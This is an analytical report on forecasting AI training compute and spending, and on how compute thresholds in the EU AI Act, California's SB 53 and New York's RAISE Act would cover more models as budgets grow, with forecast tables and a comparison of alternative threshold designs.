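Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Methods were nearly the same within each family, so most of the difference between its models came from compute. A single value of γ explained 91% of the remaining variation in time horizons, and 95% after they allowed for the larger models having too little data for their size. The gains seemed to level off a little for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues did not treat two families as decisive evidence, and they inferred most of the time horizons from other tests.

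One forecast uses OpenAI's own projections, in which growth in compute spending slows from about 2028. If the earlier trend continued, AI could do month-long tasks with 50% reliability by 2029, but with the slowdown this takes until 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

In OpenAI's record, R&D compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year. If the two keep growing together and spending on R&D compute doubles every year, compute grows 2.8-fold a year and the horizon doubles every eight months. If spending stays flat, only better chips add compute, and the horizon doubles about every 25 months.

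The main objection is that better methods could make up for slower growth in compute. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by assuming in their main model that only experiments improve methods. They acknowledge that this excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems do the research and speed up their own improvement without more chips. In an appendix, they add research labour to the model. The result stays the same if research labour grows in step with compute, but AI researchers could make that labour grow much faster.

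The effect of a spending slowdown depends on how fast methods keep improving. By their estimate, better methods make compute about 3.5 times as effective each year. If that continued even with flat spending, effective compute would still grow 4.9-fold a year, compared with about 11.6-fold before. The time horizon would then double every 11 months instead of every 25. GPT-5 shows that a better method can beat a larger run, but OpenAI was increasing its spending on R&D compute at the time, so it doesn't show how fast methods would improve without that growth.

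OpenAI has also increased its planned spending since Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast. If the company can raise the money, the slowdown could come later than in their scenario.

### Forecasting appetite as a distribution

Cotra gave a wide probability distribution for the compute that transformative AI would need, but single values for spending growth and progress in methods. Astral Codex Ten quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying that this made the model overconfident. A forecast of willingness to spend also needs a distribution. It should probably be lopsided, because investors can stop funding much faster than builders can speed up.

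Suppose spending on the largest run grows 2.5 times a year, but each year there is a 10% chance of a bust that freezes it until after 2030. Starting from the same $1 billion run in 2026, the possibilities are:

| Years of growth before the bust | Chance | Cost in 2030 | Size in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | $1 billion | 4e27 |
| 1 | 9% | $2.5 billion | 1e28 |
| 2 | 8% | $6 billion | 2e28 |
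| 3 | 7% | $16 billion | 6e28 |
| 4 (no bust by 2030) | 66% | $39 billion | 1.5e29 |

The most likely result and the median are both 1.5e29 FLOP, but a single-number forecast would omit the 27% chance that the run is no more than about a sixth of that size. Average spending is $28 billion, well below the median.

The 10% annual chance of a bust is a judgement. Interest rates on the loans for Anthropic's chips imply a chance of default of at most about 5% a year, but a bust could be more likely than a default, because investors could stop increasing their spending without any developer defaulting. The United States has had a panic, crisis or severe downturn about every four and a half years, though many would not have stopped a technology boom. A reasonable range might therefore be 5% to 20% a year. The chance of reaching 2030 without a bust falls from 81% at the low end of that range to 41%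 at the high end.

A fuller forecast would also vary the growth rate, since both 1.5 and 3.5 times a year are plausible while investors remain confident. The bust could be milder or worse than a freeze, and it should start to affect compute about a year after it starts to affect new orders.

Delays need a separate adjustment. Forecasters can push back builders' announced opening dates by the delays of similar projects. On the 2.5× path, a six-month delay reduces the size of the run at any given date by a factor of about 1.9.

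It also helps to forecast a developer's total compute budget separately from the share that goes to its largest run. Otherwise a forecaster could mistake a change of method, like OpenAI's in 2025, for a drop in willingness to spend.

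## What spending-driven growth does to compute thresholds in law

Forecasts of training compute also matter to lawmakers, because some laws apply to an AI model only if its training used more than a fixed number of FLOP. As developers spend more on training runs, these laws cover more models and companies without being amended.

### The thresholds and the duties behind them

| Measure | Compute threshold | Test in dollars | Status in December 2026 |
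|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 1e25 FLOP | None | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 1e26 FLOP | $500 million of yearly revenue, for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1e26 FLOP | Same as California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 1e26 FLOP | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | 1e26 FLOP | $100 million of training cost | Vetoed in September 2024 |

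The EU's threshold is the lowest and carries the heaviest penalties. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the text as of July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the model's provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the threshold suggests, and the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

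According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand access to a model, order its withdrawal, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. National Law Review reports that amendments in 2026 postponed other parts of the AI Act but not the rules for general-purpose models.

California's SB 53 has two levels of duties, set out in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Anyone who has trained a model with more than 1e26 operations, or has started to, must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates also had over $500 million in revenue the year before, the developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries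 of the risks from using its models internally. An Illinois law that appears similar, SB 315, starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, at first applied to developers who had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. It also covered smaller models trained on a larger model's output if the computing cost more than $5 million (Mondaq, *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). An amendment signed on 27 March 2026 brought the law close to California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It replaced the spending test with the revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Developers have only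 72 hours to report an incident, and the large ones must register with the state by 1 January 2027 (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026).

The two abandoned measures both set a threshold of 1e26 FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report runs above it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) records that the order also required reports on clusters faster than 1e20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s. SB 1047 would have applied only to runs above the threshold that also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Governor Newsom vetoed it, arguing among other things that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

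President Trump revoked the executive order, and no federal threshold appears to have replaced it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) includes no federal successor in its list of existing threshold rules as of September 2026, though the list also omits the state laws. The state thresholds may not last either. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) reports that a December 2025 order told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard".

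### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers mostly care about what a model can do, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, gives four reasons for using compute as a stand-in. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. A developer can calculate the total before training starts. Outsiders can check it roughly from the number of chips and the length of the run. And runs that use more compute cost more, so a high threshold exempts small companies. The last reason holds only while large runs stay expensive.

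Lennart Heim, who worked on that study, and Leonie Koessler had argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute only as a first filter, to choose which models to examine. The results of the examination should then determine what precautions a developer has to take.

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the nonprofit lab of the AI company Cohere, objected in the same year that the link between compute and risk is too unstable to write into law. Better methods let small models overtake larger ones. A model can also become more capable after training by using more compute before it answers, which training thresholds don't count. In an example Ansari gives, this extra compute might let a model trained with 1e24 FLOP do what would otherwise take 1e26 FLOP of training. Ansari doesn't cite a measurement for this hundredfold saving, but it is true that a model can do more with less training compute.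 GPT-5, for example, was better than GPT-4.5 and very likely took less compute to train.

Defenders of thresholds accept most of Hooker's argument but reply that an imperfect filter is acceptable if someone can correct its mistakes. The European Commission can do this by including a model below the EU's threshold or exempting one above it. A model below 1e26 FLOP falls outside California's SB 53 however capable it is, and the state's Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition to the legislature. The department must consider whether to do so for the first time by January 2027. Hooker's objection is therefore much stronger against the American laws than against the European one.

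Erben and colleagues describe how even a good compute threshold would fail if developers could keep making one old base model more capable through post-training that used little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025. Post-training has since become a large expense, and SB 53 counts the compute used for it, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the developer adds later.

### How the line comes within reach

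Renting H100s for a run of 1e26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 a year, the same run will cost $28 million to $36 million after four years, and a run of 1e25 FLOP will cost around $3 million. Training entirely in 8-bit arithmetic would halve these costs, because 8-bit operations are faster than 16-bit ones but count the same toward the thresholds.

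Rising budgets bring developers to the line much sooner than cheaper chips alone would. Take a company whose largest run costs $20 million, a seventh of the price of 1e26 FLOP. If its budget stays flat and chips improve 1.4-fold a year, it reaches the line after

ln 7 / ln 1.4 ≈ 5.8 years

If it also spends 2.5 times as much each year, its runs grow 3.5-fold a year and it gets there in 1.6 years.

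Whether lawmakers should raise the threshold in response depends on its purpose. To keep picking out the most advanced models, the EU's threshold would have to grow roughly in step with the largest runs, or about fourfold a year. The 1e25 FLOP that negotiators agreed on in December 2023 would then reach 6.4e26 by December 2026, more than Grok 4's training compute. To cover every model as capable as a 1e25 FLOP model was in 2023, the threshold would instead have to fall as methods improve. If better methods triple what a given amount of compute can achieve each year, it would be 3.7e23 by the same date. The two figures differ by a factor of about 1,700, and the actual threshold is between them.

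Erben and colleagues prefer a threshold that follows the frontier. They advised the Commission to raise it to 1e26 FLOP, target the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and review it twice a year. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on their own companies. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update. The July text still has 1e25.

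### Counting the models above the line

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts these counts from six inputs, including investment in the largest run. It first calculates the size of that run, then assigns smaller sizes to other models based on the pattern since 2010, adjusting for how many developers stay close to the leader. Finally, it draws as many models from this distribution as developers are likely to publish.

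| Scenario | Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | Models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

Investment differs 33-fold between the conservative and aggressive scenarios, but the 2030 count of models above 1e26 FLOP differs less than ninefold, even though the scenarios also vary how many models are published and how many come close to the largest in size. Once the largest run is far above 1e26 FLOP, making it larger adds few models above that threshold. Investment matters more for a higher threshold. The first model above 1e28 FLOP appears in 2027 in the aggressive scenario and in 2029 in the conservative one.

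Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start from the world's AI computing as a whole. They assume that it grows about 4.1-fold a year, that 30% to 40% of it goes into training released models, and that the largest model takes between 5% and 50% of that share. Their median forecasts are:

| Models | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1e25 FLOP, total so far | 23 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
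| Above 1e26 FLOP, total so far | 0 | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Above 1e27 FLOP, total so far | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest, new that year | 31 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The 90% ranges for 2028 are wide, at 103 to 306 models above 1e25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 1e26. Every actual count from 2020 to 2023 fell within the range that Kumar and Manning's method predicted, but this is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data from the same years.

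Later model counts are a better test of the forecast. By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models at or above 1e25 FLOP, and another 22 that might be. Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 34 by then, almost exactly the number found. At 1e26 FLOP, the list had only Grok 3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Adding Grok 4 and the revised estimate for GPT-4.5 makes four by July 2025. That is at the lower end of the 3 to 11 predicted for the end of the year, and several developers chose smaller runs in 2025. The evidence since then is thin because developers publish less. Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold within months, which fits the forecasts but isn't a count of models that had passed it.

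The number of companies covered matters to a regulator as well as the number of models, since one company can reuse much of its safety work across models. The 33 models came from 12 developers. According to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters of the EU's code of practice, which tells providers how to comply, wrote its safety chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. The number of companies over the fixed line was therefore already near the top of that range in mid-2025, although some of the 12 may not offer their models in Europe. A line at 1e26 FLOP would have covered only xAI, OpenAI and probably Anthropic.

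The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With 77 models, that is about one person for every two models. If the unit does not grow, there would be one person for every four or five of the 165 models forecast for 2028.

### Four kinds of line in three futures

Lawmakers could replace a fixed compute threshold with another kind of rule. A relative threshold would move with the largest training run to date, and might cover every model within a factor of ten of it. A dollar threshold would cover any run above a certain cost. A company-based rule, which Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025, would cover every developer that spends more than a certain amount on AI research, regardless of the size of its individual runs.

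We can compare them using three hypothetical developers in 2026, when 1e26 FLOP costs $100 million to rent. Each spends 12.5 times as much on R&D compute as on its largest run, as OpenAI did in 2024.

| Developer | Largest run (FLOP) | Cost of that run | R&D compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1e27 | $1 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Challenger | 2e26 | $200 million | $2.5 billion |
| Small lab | 3e25 | $30 million | $375 million |

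In 2026, all four kinds of rule can give the same result. A line at 1e26 FLOP, at a tenth of the largest run, at $100 million per run or at $1 billion of R&D compute a year covers the leader and the challenger but not the small lab. They give different results once spending changes:

| Rule | Spending keeps rising | Spending collapses | Money leaves final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e26 FLOP | All three | Leader and small lab | Nobody |
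| A tenth of the largest run to date | Leader and challenger | Leader and small lab | Nobody |
| $100 million per run | All three | Leader | Nobody |
| $1 billion of R&D compute a year | All three | Leader | Leader and challenger |

If spending keeps rising, for example by 2.5-fold a year until 2030, and chips improve 1.4-fold a year, every training run will be 150 times larger by then. The small lab would spend over $1 billion on a run of 4.5e27 FLOP. The fixed compute threshold would cover that lab and anyone else who can spend $26 million on a run, which could include hundreds of companies and universities. The dollar threshold would cover fewer developers, because a run would have to cost $100 million to reach it, enough to buy nearly 4e26 FLOP.

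Only the relative threshold still exempts the small lab, even though its model took more than four times as much compute as the leader's did in 2026. That exemption is a serious gap if the danger comes from what a model can do. The relative threshold is the better choice if the danger comes mainly from being first to a new ability, before anyone has prepared for it. Kumar and Manning also say the choice depends on whether risk follows absolute compute or distance from the frontier.

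Suppose instead that spending collapses. The leader cuts its largest run to $250 million, the challenger closes, and the small lab carries on as before. Because chips keep improving, the small lab's $30 million buys 1.2e26 FLOP by 2030, so it crosses the fixed line without spending more. The relative line also stays where it is, because nobody has broken the 2026 record.

In a crash, falling chip rents would immediately take some training runs below the $100 million threshold, just as the 30% rise in rents in early 2026 would have pushed an $80 million run above it. Such a rule is stricter when chips are scarce than when they are cheap, although a run's risk doesn't depend on the price of renting chips.

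A bust could also leave powerful models with owners whom the law doesn't cover. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to train a frontier model. On a plain reading, a company that buys a bankrupt developer's model and trains nothing of its own would fall outside the definition.

In the last case, the leader and the challenger keep their budgets but spend them on experiments and smaller models, training no new model above 8e25 FLOP. Every rule based on the size of a single run then misses their new models, and only the company-based rule still covers them. If a developer puts a tenth of its R&D compute into final runs, it could spend $10 billion on R&D compute and train ten models a year, each just under the 1e26 FLOP threshold. If the money went into inference, even a rule based on R&D compute might miss it, and the law would need to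 use revenue or total compute.

California's revenue test doesn't help here, because revenue counts only after a company passes 1e26 FLOP. New York dropped its clause on models trained on a larger model's output when it copied California's definitions. The EU is better protected because its threshold is low enough to cover most sizable commercial models and the Commission can add others. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may also apply to models a company never releases.

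American laws handle the last of these futures worst, and it has partly arrived, since final training runs already use less than half of R&D compute. A company-based rule would fix that, but it would miss a small company with an unusually efficient method. It would make sense to cover developers that pass either a compute threshold or a spending threshold. Current state laws apply their heavier duties only to developers that pass both tests.

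### Can a threshold change how much companies spend?

Crossing a compute threshold doesn't cost the largest developers enough to make them train smaller models. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is less than 1% of the cost of a 1e26 FLOP run on H100s. The EU's fines are far larger (3% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue would have been $390 million, about the cost of GPT-4.5's run), but a company can avoid them by following the rules, without training a smaller model.

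Compliance costs probably depend much more on the number of models than on their size. Suppose testing, paperwork and legal advice cost $2 million per model. That would add 0.2% to the cost of a $1 billion run. For a run of 1e25 FLOP, it would add 20% in 2026, when the run costs about $10 million, and over 75% by 2030, when it costs $2.6 million. A fixed threshold would therefore do little to restrain the largest runs, but it could discourage smaller developers more every year. This is a good reason for the EU to raise its threshold or lighten the requirements for models well behind the frontier.

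Developers near a threshold might also stop just short of it, though the rules make some kinds of avoidance difficult. Under SB 53, splitting one large run into several stages doesn't avoid the threshold, because later training counts towards the total. The EU leaves more room for companies that modify someone else's model, since they become its provider only if they use more than a third of the original's training compute.

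There is little evidence that anyone has held a run below a threshold. Six of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list have estimates between 1.0e25 and 1.2e25 FLOP, just above the EU's threshold. We would expect few models in that range if developers were avoiding the threshold. But these six came out before the EU's duties began in August 2025, so their developers had less reason to avoid it. Both forecasts of model counts leave out any effect of regulation.

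Outsiders would have trouble detecting such avoidance. Estimates of training compute based on test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a run of 9e25 FLOP looks much the same as one of 1.5e26. Regulators rely on developers' own figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no jurisdiction with an independent technical way to check them. Erben and colleagues suggest asking developers for two separate calculations, one based on the chips used and the other on the model's size and data. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, so comparing them would expose only large lies.

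A leading developer could raise a relative threshold by announcing a huge run, which might free its competitors from the rules, or keep it low by saying nothing. Developers slightly behind the leader would not know when they started training whether the law would apply to them when they finished. Erben and colleagues warn that a regulator who keeps revising the threshold would face much the same problems. They still lean towards that approach, because a permanent body could keep checking how well compute tracks capability and build technical expertise.
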